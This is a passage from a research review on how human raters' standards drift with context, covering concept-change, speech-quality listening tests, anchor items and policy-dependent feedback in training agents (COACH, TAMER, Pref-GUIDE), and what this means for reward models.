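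The effect with feedback is more dependable than the effect without it. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite three experiments in which people without feedback judged whether two photographs showed the same face. When matches or mismatches became rare, people became readier to report the rare kind in one experiment and slightly readier in another, but didn't change significantly in the third. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a T among Ls. When Ts were rare, the 106 people who got feedback missed a larger share of them. The 98 who got no feedback raised more false alarms instead, and their miss rate didn't reliably change.

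An earlier blood-cell experiment by Trueblood and colleagues also made people more reluctant to say yes, without giving feedback, by telling them the share of blast cells before each block. Levari and colleagues had warned people that blue dots would become less common, but not how rare they would be. A rater who knows only that the model has improved may have too little information to correct for the change.

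### Effects from one trial to the next

Robert Wilson proposed a simpler explanation of the dot results in a 2018 preprint, *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change*. Even when the mix of dots never changes, people's answers depend partly on the preceding dots and on their own preceding answers. Devine and colleagues set out Wilson's equation for the probability that a person calls dot t blue, which is equivalent to

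pₜ = σ(β₀ + β_f fₜ + β_F Fₜ + β_C Cₜ).

The function σ is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula. The term fₜ is the color of the current dot, Fₜ sums the colors of earlier dots, and Cₜ sums the person's earlier answers, with recent ones counting most. The β terms are weights fitted to people's answers.

An example shows how this could produce the shift. Blue counts as +1 and purple as −1, and F and C are averages. In this example, β_F is set to −1, so that earlier purple dots make the next one look bluer, and β_C is set to 0.5, so that people tend to repeat their answers. With an even mix of blue and purple dots, F and C are both about 0, and a perfectly ambiguous dot has a 50% chance of being called blue. If only 6% of dots are blue and most answers are correct, F and C are both about −0.88. The sum inside the parentheses is 0.44, and the chance of "blue" rises to 61%. If β_C were 1, the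 two influences would cancel and rarity would have no effect.

Wilson presents evidence that these effects operate all the time. The model used the behavior of people who saw a constant mix of cases to predict how far labels would shift when one kind became rare. The same approach accounted for the results with faces and research proposals.

*Perceptual contrast and response assimilation in sequential categorization without feedback* (Hampton, 2017) found the same two influences in judgments of animals and faces. People's judgments moved away from the previous item and toward their previous answer. This fits the idea that essay scores follow earlier scores because raters anchor on the marks they just gave, not because they look for similarities with the essays they just read.

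If Wilson is right, the dots have not permanently changed what people mean by "blue", and their labels should recover as older trials lose influence. Lyu and colleagues give a conflicting explanation, in which a long run of "not blue" answers makes people more likely to say "blue". In Wilson's model, those answers have the opposite effect, and seeing the purple dots makes people more likely to say "blue". Having people watch a run of purple dots without answering would help decide between the two explanations, because only Wilson's model predicts a shift in that case. However, the model has no term for feedback, so it would need different weights to explain why feedback reverses the effect.

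### Replications and limits

The effect varies with age. Devine and colleagues tested 60 young adults and 60 people aged 60 or over. Among older adults for whom blue dots became rare, the share who identified the dot one-third of the way from purple to blue as blue rose from 30% to 58%, a smaller change than among the young. Their judgments of research proposals did not shift significantly. The older adults were more likely to repeat earlier answers in the dot task, which weakens the shift in Wilson's model, but they also took longer to respond.

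Response time could matter a great deal for annotation. Wilson noted that the smallest effects in the original experiments came from the research proposals, which appeared about five seconds apart, while the dots appeared less than one second apart. Someone judging an agent's work may spend several minutes on each item. If the influence of earlier items fades with time, the effect could be much weaker in annotation than the dot experiments suggest.

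Other replications are less conclusive. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 students whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described a mental illness. As clear cases became rare, students applied the label more readily, but the effect was small (p = 0.02). The researchers estimated that the study had only a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

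In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which runs replications of psychology studies, failed to replicate an experiment in which 419 women called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. The replication, with 201 women, found a much smaller effect in the same direction that was not statistically significant. The design that both studies used may explain the failure, because most of the bodies that people found ambiguous were in the group that became rare, which left few trials on which a shift could appear. A study of AI behavior could have the same problem if it removed borderline answers along with the bad ones.

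In a computer simulation by Albrecht and Spektor, judgments shifted in the opposite direction from those in the original dot experiment. They trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, first with an even mix and then with 90% from one category. When they tested it on another uneven mix, it correctly identified only 61% of the rare category but almost all of the common one. It had shown no such bias on an even mix.

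Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect, though they acknowledge that more complex systems might behave differently. But the network learned from correct labels, so it resembles people who receive feedback, and they also become slower to report rare cases.

### When an agent's failures become rare

None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI agent, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference. As real failures become rare, raters who never learn whether they were right may start to label borderline cases as failures, while raters who are regularly corrected may miss some real failures. For example, once an agent has stopped making most serious booking errors, a rater who gets no corrections might mark a missing refund warning as a failure. A rater who gets them regularly might overlook the occasional ticket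 booked for the wrong day.

Either shift could distort a developer's view of progress. Suppose the violation rates for Meta's chat characters, 26.6% at the start and 5.8% at the end, were accurate and a rater had a d′ of 2. With a neutral criterion, the rater would flag 34% of responses at the start and 20% at the end. If the criterion had loosened to −0.5 by the end, the rater would still flag 34%, so the developer would see no improvement even though violations had fallen by more than three-quarters. About five in six of the flagged responses would be acceptable, and a reward model trained on the labels would learn to penalize them.

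If the criterion had risen to 0.5 instead, the rater would flag only 10% of responses, and the model would look much better. But the rater would miss 31% of the remaining violations, compared with 16% under a neutral criterion, and the reward model would learn to score the missed violations as acceptable.

It is hard to predict which shift paid annotators will show, because many get delayed, partial feedback rather than immediate feedback or none. For example, a reviewer may comment a few days later on a small share of their labels. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of delayed or partial feedback are still unknown. A reviewer who reads the same queue may also have drifted in the same direction as the annotators, in which case the corrections would reinforce the shift.

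## Listening tests that vary the quality of the whole set

Researchers who build speech synthesizers, which turn text into speech, routinely ask listeners to rate the output, and a few have deliberately varied the quality of the whole set of clips. These experiments are closer to the evaluation of AI agents than those using colored dots or exam scores, because people are rating the output of machines that improve over time. The main difference is that a listener can usually judge how natural a clip sounds within seconds, while an evaluator may have to check an agent's work for errors.

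In the standard test, listeners hear one clip at a time and rate each from 1 to 5. The average rating is the mean opinion score (MOS), which researchers often treat as a fixed property of a system. But listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, however good or bad the clips are. Audio researchers call this range-equalizing bias, or the "rubber ruler" effect. If the bias is strong, the weakest clip in a set of excellent ones may get a 1.

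### Removing the weaker systems

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from an earlier test in which 304 listeners rated clips from 187 systems. The systems covered more than a decade of work, and some were recordings of real people. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked the systems by their original scores and reused the clips in four new tests, with the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. Nobody could take part in more than one new test. Each time they halved the number of systems, they doubled the number of clips per system, so every listener still rated between 176 and 187 clips.

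| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest drop from the original score | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 |

Listeners who heard only the top 11 systems gave many 1s, a score that no clip from those systems had received in the original test. The system that came last among them, a 2011 synthesizer labeled BC2011-G, scored 1.28 points lower than before, almost a third of the scale's length. The best systems' scores hardly changed, and the largest rise was 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader.

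This pattern fits range-frequency theory better than the simple form of adaptation-level theory, which predicts an equal drop for every system.

A drop of 1.28 points is the extreme case. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Baba, Nakata and colleagues, 2024) compared old and new scores on some of the same clips. Its figures imply a typical (root mean square) difference of about 0.64 points in the 46-system test and 0.47 points in the 23-system test.

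The narrower tests caused these shifts, but they also separated similar systems better. Among the top 11 systems, only 2 of the 55 possible pairs differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 when listeners heard only those 11. A listener who uses the low scores for terrible voices has only a point or two left for distinguishing good ones. *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023 (2023)* describes the same problem in a competition between synthesizers. Two baseline systems scored so low that they compressed the scale for the best entries, so the organizers retested the best three or four separately.

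The drawback is that scores from the narrow and wide tests are no longer comparable. Cooper and Yamagishi recommend a narrow range to researchers who want to find differences between similar systems, but warn that the worst system in the group may then score poorly even if it is quite good.

Listeners probably didn't judge the clips only against each other. Even in the 11-system test, they gave high ratings more often than low ones, which Cooper and Yamagishi take as a sign that listeners kept some absolute sense of quality. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because five of the 11 "systems" were recordings of real people. If those recordings clustered near the top of the set in quality, listeners who rated each clip only by where it fell between the best and worst would also have given mostly high ratings.

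The size of the drops is better evidence. If listeners had no outside standard, they should have rated the weakest of the 11 systems close to the bottom of the scale. A system previously ranked in the top 6% would presumably have had to fall by more than 1.28 points to get there.

### Other explanations for the changes

The new tests changed the listeners as well as the range of quality. All the new listeners were native English speakers, and Cooper and Yamagishi don't report the first language of the original ones. Different groups of listeners can give different scores. In *ODAQ (2024)*, a collection of audio ratings from two laboratories, average scores differed between the laboratories for most kinds of distortion.

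If the new listeners had just been stricter, the best systems would have dropped too. But native speakers might notice odd stress or intonation that other people miss, and mark down only the systems with those faults. The new tests all used native speakers, so comparing them with one another avoids this problem. BC2011-G's score dropped by 0.89 points in the test with 23 systems and by 1.28 in the test with 11, so about 0.4 points of the drop came with no change in the listeners' first language. That figure is imprecise because one test had only 48 listeners and the other 24.

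A narrower range of quality also can't explain why BC2011-G lost so many places, because it should spread systems apart without reordering them. BC2011-G was among the top 11 in the original test, but *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) ranks it 34th of 46 and 21st of 23 on clips from the new tests. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that its original rank was unreliable. Part of the 1.28-point drop therefore probably reflects a lower opinion of this system that listeners would have formed whatever else they heard.

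Another possible explanation is luck. Choosing systems by their earlier scores favors those that happened to get generous ratings, and their scores should fall on a second test even if nothing else changes. But each original score was the average of 304 ratings. Even if those ratings were as scattered as a five-point scale allows, with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error would be 2/√304, or about 0.11 points. Luck could change the order of closely matched systems, but it could not lower a score by a whole point.

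The rise in significant differences is harder to interpret. Across the four new tests, the number of significantly different pairs was 11, 17, 25 and 25, while the number of ratings per system was 128, 256, 384 and 384. A test with more ratings can detect smaller differences, so the rise across these tests may have little to do with the range of quality. Listeners in the narrower tests also heard more clips from each system, up to 16, and may have learned to recognize its flaws.

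Comparing the new tests with the original one gives stronger evidence. The 46-system test separated 17 of the top pairs, while the original separated only 2, even though the original had more ratings per system. The number of ratings therefore can't explain the improvement, but a difference in the listeners might. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign listeners from one pool to a wide or narrow set and use the same number of clips and ratings for each system.

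### Older voices beside newer ones

Adding better systems to a test can lower the other systems' scores too. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate the best system of each older synthesis type from a 2013 competition alongside four modern systems. The older systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, three of them kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. The presence of better voices seems to have pushed the older voices' scores closer together at the lower end of the scale.

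However, nine years had passed, and listeners may have become used to better synthetic voices before the test began. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) lists such changes in expectations among the weaknesses of mean opinion scores. The drop could therefore come from the modern systems in the test, those the listeners had heard elsewhere, or both.

The same researchers ran four follow-up experiments. *ADAPT's Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from their research center, reports that scores changed when either better or worse systems were present. This makes it less likely that changing expectations fully explain the effect.

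Published scores for the synthesizer Tacotron 2 may reflect the same process across a whole field. Cooper and Yamagishi report that it scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 paper and 3.01 in a 2022 paper. The listeners, sentences and training data also differed, so the decline is weak evidence by itself. But researchers tend to compare each new system with other recent ones, which unintentionally narrows the range of quality.

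In the same way, ratings of an AI agent might not show its progress if the developer stopped showing raters its early versions. The improvement would be easier to see if the same raters also judged some of the agent's earlier work.

### Anchor items in audio tests

One remedy is to give every listener the same anchor items, which are items of known quality that keep ratings consistent. In MUSHRA, a common audio test, listeners compare several versions of one recording and rate each from 0 to 100. The set always includes the undamaged original and one or more deliberately degraded versions, which serve as the anchor items.

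*Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* (Zieliński, 2015) shows that including anchor items doesn't stop listeners from using the rating scale differently when the rest of the set changes. Zieliński made versions of a 20-second jazz-rock excerpt by removing different amounts of the high frequencies. One set of 11 versions was mostly good and the other mostly poor, but both contained the original, a low-quality anchor, a mid-quality anchor and three other shared versions. He assigned 120 inexperienced listeners to four groups, and each group heard only one set.

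The mid-quality anchor scored 27.3 points higher in the mostly poor set than in the mostly good one. The original and the low-quality anchor, at the two ends of the range, scored about the same in both sets. Zieliński discarded more listeners as unreliable from the groups that heard mostly good versions (16 of 60) than from those that heard mostly poor ones (5 of 60), but this imbalance seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

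Range-frequency theory explains why the anchor items failed. The anchors fixed the best and worst quality in each set, but not how many versions ranked below the middling one. That version ranked above two of the other ten in the mostly good set and seven of the other ten in the mostly poor set. If range and rank count equally, the theory predicts a 25-point difference between its ratings in the two sets, close to the difference Zieliński found.

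In two earlier experiments with experienced listeners, the largest differences were smaller: 22 and 17 points. Zieliński tentatively concludes that inexperienced listeners are more susceptible to the bias. He had also expected that showing one slider at a time would reduce it, because listeners could no longer see all their ratings side by side and spread them out, but it did not. Verbal labels on the scale do not seem to be the main cause either. In *Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025), Balyka and Zieliński tested labeled and unlabeled scales on more than 120 listeners and found that an uneven mix of quality distorted ratings more than the labels did.

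Zieliński (2016) reviews fifteen years of listening data in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* and concludes that these methods are inherently relative. He advises researchers not to assume that a number on the scale corresponds to a fixed label such as "good".

Lechler and Balić tried to reduce the problem by having listeners rate one system at a time against a fixed original and a fixed anchor item. The results mostly agreed with standard MUSHRA tests, differing by at most about half a point out of 100 in one experiment and 3.4 points in another. But standard MUSHRA scores themselves depend on context, so this agreement doesn't show that the new scores are unaffected by it.

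The choice of anchor item still mattered in this design. When Lechler and Balić used a better anchor item, four high-quality codecs, which compress and reconstruct speech, received lower scores, and two of them swapped ranks. The better anchor made some codecs easier to tell apart but the two best harder. Lechler and Balić could not fully explain the change in order, since the order found with the poorer anchor also appeared in ordinary ratings, which had no anchor beside each clip.

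The kind of fault in an anchor item also matters. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balić, 2025), participants found it harder to judge quality when the anchor item was a muffled recording but the codecs had other kinds of distortion. Listeners can also rate an item differently if they know it is an anchor. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group rated muffled clips much lower when they served as anchor items than when they appeared among other muffled clips, perhaps because the training had mentioned "anchors".

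Anchor items can still reveal a shift, as the middling one did in Zieliński's experiment, and they may help link separate sessions. A more direct way to remove the influence of other items is to have each listener rate only one clip. Zieliński cites evidence that this can reduce context effects, but it requires many more listeners and may miss small differences. People who see only one item can also compare it with others they think of themselves, as they did when they rated the size of the number 9.

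### Models trained on the scores

Speech researchers also train models to predict mean opinion scores, much as AI developers train reward models. In a 2024 competition, teams had to predict scores from the 46-system and 23-system tests without seeing any of those tests' ratings. A baseline model trained on the original 187-system scores typically missed a system's score in the 46-system test by about one point.

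Baba and colleagues did much better, with a typical error of only 0.27 points, by fine-tuning their model on ratings from a separate test of roughly the best half of the systems. They also trained a version on several datasets at once, labeling each rating with the test it came from. When this version predicted scores as if for the original test, its typical error rose to 0.68 points, but it ranked the systems almost as accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.94. Its ability to rank systems carried over to the narrower set, but the level of its scores did not.

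If a reward model is trained on ratings pooled from different weeks, labeling each rating with its batch might let the model learn how lenient each batch of raters was, but a new batch would have a label the model had never seen. *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper, 2025) warns against combining scores from separate listening tests, but reports that combining them works better when researchers first convert each listener's ratings into comparisons between pairs of clips.

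## Experiments with people training an agent

People training an agent expect it to improve, unlike listeners rating a speech clip, and may score an action partly by whether it is better than what the agent usually does. Researchers call such feedback policy-dependent because an action's score depends on the policy of the agent that took it. The main evidence comes from an online experiment with a virtual dog.

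### The virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a dog. The dog was supposed to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green. An "alright" dog avoided the green but took a detour, going left, then up, then to the goal. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided green.

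All participants saw examples of the three behaviors before they started. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their own dog bad, alright or good at the task. After every step the dog took, participants set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, and zero meant doing nothing.

Training lasted for three walks from the same starting square. The dog ignored all feedback. For two walks it behaved as its label said, and on the third walk every dog took the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the scores for the first step of that third walk, which was the same step in every group:

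| First two walks | Third walk | Mean score for its first step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright (improving) | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Alright (steady) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Alright (degrading) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On average, people in the improving group, whose dog had been bad, mildly praised the step, while the other two groups scolded the dog for it. The improving and steady groups differed by 28% of the scale's length, within the range of context effects that Parducci listed. The improving group differed reliably from each of the other two (p < 0.01), but those two did not differ reliably from each other.

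The published paper doesn't give the number of participants. Judging from its means, standard deviations and test statistics, each group probably had roughly 15 to 25 people. That is enough to detect a gap of 28 points but not one of 7 or 8, so the steady group's harsher feedback is not good evidence of a real difference from the degrading group.

Trainers in the improving group also disagreed. If half of them gave 24 or more and the mean was 9.8, the other half must have averaged below zero. Some trainers evidently still gave negative feedback to a dog that had just stopped walking through the green.

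### What the trainers may have been reacting to

The result looks like contrast, but the design allows several other explanations. People with a bad dog had watched two bad walks and had read that their dog was bad, and either could have lowered their expectations. An experimenter could separate the two by showing everyone the same walks and varying only the label, or by leaving the label out. The difference matters for annotation because a developer can change what raters believe about a model without changing the items they rate.

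The dog may also have seemed to obey in only one of the groups. There, someone who had scolded it twice for walking through green squares then saw it avoid them, and might well have praised it for listening. In the steady group, the dog made the same detour again after two scoldings, and irritation would explain why that group gave such low scores. A rater scoring a queue of finished answers has no such history with them, unless the rater knows that the answers come from a model learning from the scores.

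The paper reports scores for only one step, the first at which the improving and degrading dogs departed from their earlier behavior. That made it a sensible choice, but the trainers in the improving group might have grown used to the better route by the third or fourth step, in which case the shift would matter much less over a long session.

### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that trainers score an action by how much it improves on the agent's current behavior. Reinforcement learning already has a name for that quantity, the advantage:

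A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the agent's situation and a is an action. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterward, with later rewards usually counting for less. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows the policy from now on, including for the current action. V(s) is the average of the Q values in that situation, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe the advantage as the relative gain over the average action in that situation.

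Suppose a booking agent can do three things. It can book the wrong day (Q = 10), book the right train without the refund warning (Q = 50) or book it with the warning (Q = 90). A poor policy chooses these 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, so

V = 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 90 = 20.

A good policy has the percentages the other way round, and its V is 80. If the choice has no effect on how well the agent does later, the Q values are the same for both policies, and the advantages are as follows:

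| Booking | Poor policy (V = 20) | Good policy (V = 80) | Perfect policy (V = 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong day | −10 | −70 | −80 |
| Right train, no warning | +30 | −30 | −40 |
| Right train with warning | +70 | +10 | 0 |

The poor agent's trainer praises the booking without a warning, and the good agent's trainer criticizes it equally strongly. Trainers praise the best booking less as the agent improves, and give it no praise when the agent always makes it.

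The formula works like adaptation-level theory, with V as the neutral point. In both, a change of context moves every score by the same amount, so the best booking stays 40 points ahead of the middling one whatever the policy. But V depends on what this agent usually does, while an adaptation level depends on what the rater has seen recently, from any source. A rater who has just seen poor agents and then rates one with a record of excellent work should be harsh if feedback follows the advantage function and lenient if it follows adaptation-level theory. The dog experiment doesn't show which account is right, because each person saw only one dog in training.

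The steady group doesn't fit the formula very well. If a dog always steps left, V equals the Q of stepping left, so the advantage of that step is zero, but the trainers gave it −18.3.

Correctness explains that score better. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that people use praise and punishment to signal which actions are right. A detour is wrong, so it makes sense that the steady and degrading groups scolded it. But the improving group should then have scolded it too, and on average they praised it. Trainers seem to have cared about both correctness and improvement, since neither alone explains the feedback from all three groups.

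### Rating error or useful teaching

Whether policy-dependent feedback is a fault depends on how the developer uses it. A developer who wants to know how good a booking is needs the same booking to always get the same score. When trainers score advantages, a booking without the warning gets +30 from the poor agent's trainer, while a faultless booking gets only +10 from the good agent's trainer. A reward model that treats these as fixed scores would learn that the booking without the warning is better. Trainers also cannot see the policy and have to guess it from a few actions, so they will make errors even when they sincerely try to score improvement. On this view, the developer should keep the scoring standard constant, or estimate how it changed and correct for that, before fitting a model of fixed scores.

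The argument that the shift is teaching starts from animal training. Behavior analysts teach trainers to reduce praise for a good action as it becomes habitual, to match the size of the reward to the size of the improvement, and to reward a rough approximation until the animal can do better. All three practices depend on the learner's current behavior. A trainer with an absolute standard would have to scold a badly behaved dog for every imperfect walk, which would give the dog little help in finding a better one, while a trainer who praises the detour shows the dog which way to go.

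To exploit this kind of feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It changes the policy directly, without first learning a score for each action. After feedback f on action a in situation s, the update is

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a|s),

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy, π(a|s) is the probability of the action and α sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction in which to move θ to make the action more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If f equals the advantage, the updates on average raise the policy's expected reward until no small change would improve it further.

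The same guarantee holds if f is Q minus any amount that is the same for every action in a given situation. The actions' probabilities must add up to one, so an equal push on all of them cancels out on average. A uniform shift in the trainer's scores therefore changes neither COACH's average update nor a comparison, but an uneven shift can change both.

The cancellation is less dependable in practice because it requires the agent to vary its actions according to the policy's probabilities. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft within 10 to 15 minutes. Their agent always took its most likely action, because trainers find a mixture of actions hard to judge. If a lenient trainer mildly praises a mediocre habit in such an agent, the praise will strengthen the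 habit, and the agent may never try the alternative.

Feedback about improvement also goes out of date. Once the booking agent is good, the old +30 for a booking without a warning is harmful. Arumugam and colleagues' version stores and reuses past feedback, weighting each reuse by how much more or less likely the action has become since. That corrects for a change in how often the agent takes the action, but the stored score is still a comparison with the old policy. A developer who accepts the teaching interpretation should therefore collect feedback on the current policy and use it quickly. One who regards the shift as error can keep old ratings, provided the correction works.

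### How TAMER unlearned a behavior

TAMER, an older method, assumes that the trainer has a fixed score in mind for every action in every situation. The agent learns to predict these scores and takes the action with the highest predicted score. The reasoning, given in *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), is that a trainer who judges a move has already considered its long-term consequences, so the agent does not need to add up future feedback as it would add up points in a game.

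MacGlashan and colleagues built a case where this assumption fails. They wanted a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, and TAMER added these rewards up into one large score. The trainer then taught it to drive forward for the cylinder. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

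Suppose the robot predicts a score of 8 for staying and 5 for driving, and then receives one reward, worth 1 point, for staying. If it moves its prediction halfway toward the new score, the prediction for staying drops to 4.5, and driving now has the higher score. A method that predicts fixed scores counts the praise against staying because it was lower than predicted, even though it was positive. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

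A reward model trained on ratings could go wrong in the same way if raters became stricter. It would predict lower ratings for competent bookings, although nobody meant to discourage them.

The robot demonstration shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. In the wider robot study, COACH learned five behaviors, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately reduced the praise over time, which suits COACH. One of TAMER's two failures also had a different cause, since TAMER cannot apply a single reward to a long series of past actions.

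A simulation gives a more even comparison. The agent had to cross an 8 × 5 grid while avoiding six squares, and a program supplied one of three kinds of feedback. The third learning method, Q-learning, is a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward to accumulate. Each combination of method and feedback was run 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only for reaching the goal or entering a forbidden square | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly unless feedback also counted toward earlier steps |
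| A fixed score for each action | Did poorly | Did slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| The exact advantage of each action | Mostly slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was built for. COACH worked with both fixed scores and advantages, so it is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which kind trainers will give. But the program calculated the advantages from the agent's actual policy, which no human trainer can see. Weak praise probably doesn't explain TAMER's failures here either, because under the paper's formula the simulated version added each score to a running total, which a positive score could not have lowered.

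Human feedback can cause a problem similar to the one Q-learning has with fixed scores. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 37 people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a house. On the last day, the dog walked in a loop, following part of the path and then returning to the start. The trainers' scores for the loop totaled 0.67 on average, where 1 is full praise for a single step. A dog programmed only to maximize praise would have kept repeating the loop and never entered the house.

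### Why praise fades during training

Trainers often give less feedback as a session goes on. The advantage function predicts this decline because there is less and less to improve, but fatigue would also explain it.

Ho and colleagues measured the decline in a second experiment with 41 people. The dog improved for four game days and then performed perfectly for seven. Praise for correct steps along the way fell by about 0.05 per day on a scale from −1 to 1, and was still about 0.43 on day 12. If feedback followed the advantage function, a dog that always acts correctly would get no praise for doing so again, so praise fell in the predicted direction but far too slowly.

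While the dog was still improving, the trainers rated its ability each day, and their ratings tracked its true ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. Their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.49. Difficulty perceiving improvement may be one reason why people's feedback follows it only loosely.

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain why praise faded in earlier studies, but it explains their own result poorly. Everyone in the dog experiment trained for the same three walks, and tired people would leave the slider near zero rather than switch from praise to scolding.

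Counting how often trainers respond is less informative, because people differ in what they mean by silence. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues classified 227 training sessions. In 125, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions but ignored mistakes. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. In 6, the trainer mostly punished mistakes and ignored correct actions, and in 3, the trainer rarely responded.

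These habits can make the amount of feedback rise or fall while the trainer's standard stays fixed. If an agent's accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, a trainer who responds to 90% of correct actions and 10% of mistakes will go from responding to 34% of all actions to responding to 82%. For a trainer who responds to 10% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes, the rate falls from 66% to 18%. A decline is therefore evidence of a changing standard or fatigue only if the trainer mainly rewards correct actions, as most trainers do.

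If fatigue causes the drop in feedback, feedback should stay low when the agent gets worse, whereas it should recover if trainers are responding to the agent's behavior. Knox and colleagues tested something close to this with 79 students who trained an agent to play Tetris. In one group, the agents made worse moves whenever their trainer's feedback became less frequent. In another, the agents made bad moves on a schedule copied from the first group. In the third, the agents always made the move they predicted the trainer would like best.

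The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, since a bad move is hard to notice when the agent plays badly anyway. Among these trainers, those whose agents made bad moves when feedback dropped off gave slightly more feedback than those whose agents always played their best (p < 0.1). The groups had only 10 and 16 people, selected by how well their agents learned, so this is weak evidence that bad behavior gets trainers to give more feedback. The extra bad moves didn't help the agents learn either, as agents that always played their best learned more in the full sample.

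Another experiment by Knox and colleagues bears on whether these findings apply to annotators, who may not think of themselves as teachers. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned about equally well. On both measures, the data favored no difference over a difference by more than four to one. But the experiment did not measure whether one group praised middling moves that the other criticized, so people may still reward improvement only when they think they are teaching.

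### Inconsistent feedback in real time

More recent work treats the shifting standard mainly as error and tries to remove it. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who had given continuous feedback to agents learning three video games (bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek). Each person had spent 5 minutes on bowling and 10 on each of the others. An earlier system, GUIDE, included a model trained to predict this feedback, so that the agent could go on learning after the person left.

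Ji and Chen suspected that people reward an agent for exploring early on but later expect it to head for the goal. They used an image model to find clips of similar behavior from different times in a session, and the clips often had very different scores. That shows inconsistency, but not necessarily a rising standard. Wandering attention, slow reactions, or a difference the image model missed, such as whether the agent had already searched that part of the map, could also explain the different scores. Plotting the scores of similar clips against time would have tested for a rising standard more directly.

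Pref-GUIDE's remedy assumes that a person's standard changes little within a few seconds. It takes ten consecutive clips, covering 5 seconds, and compares every pair. The clip with the higher score counts as preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, which counts as a tie. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from these comparisons. As in other comparisons, a shift that changes both clips' scores equally does not affect the result.

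With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, agents trained this way did better than GUIDE's in all three games. With all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair of clips and trained new models on the results. This version did best in every game, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it even beat agents trained with rewards that experts designed.

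The best evidence that standards shifted is that agents performed noticeably worse in a version without the 5-second limit, which compared clips from anywhere in the session. Scores from the second and ninth minutes are apparently not on the same scale, although the experiment doesn't show whether the agent's progress caused the change. The gain from voting is weaker evidence of shifting standards, because voting can't remove a shift that all 50 people share.

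Short comparisons also don't remove everything that depends on the policy. If people score improvement, the difference between two scores reflects the quality of the actions only when both were taken in the same situation, because only then is V the same. Five seconds is long enough for a treasure hunter to go from a dead end to an open corridor. A clever escape from the dead end could earn more praise than a routine step down the corridor, and the reward model would learn that the agent is better off in the dead end.

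## Order effects found in annotation records

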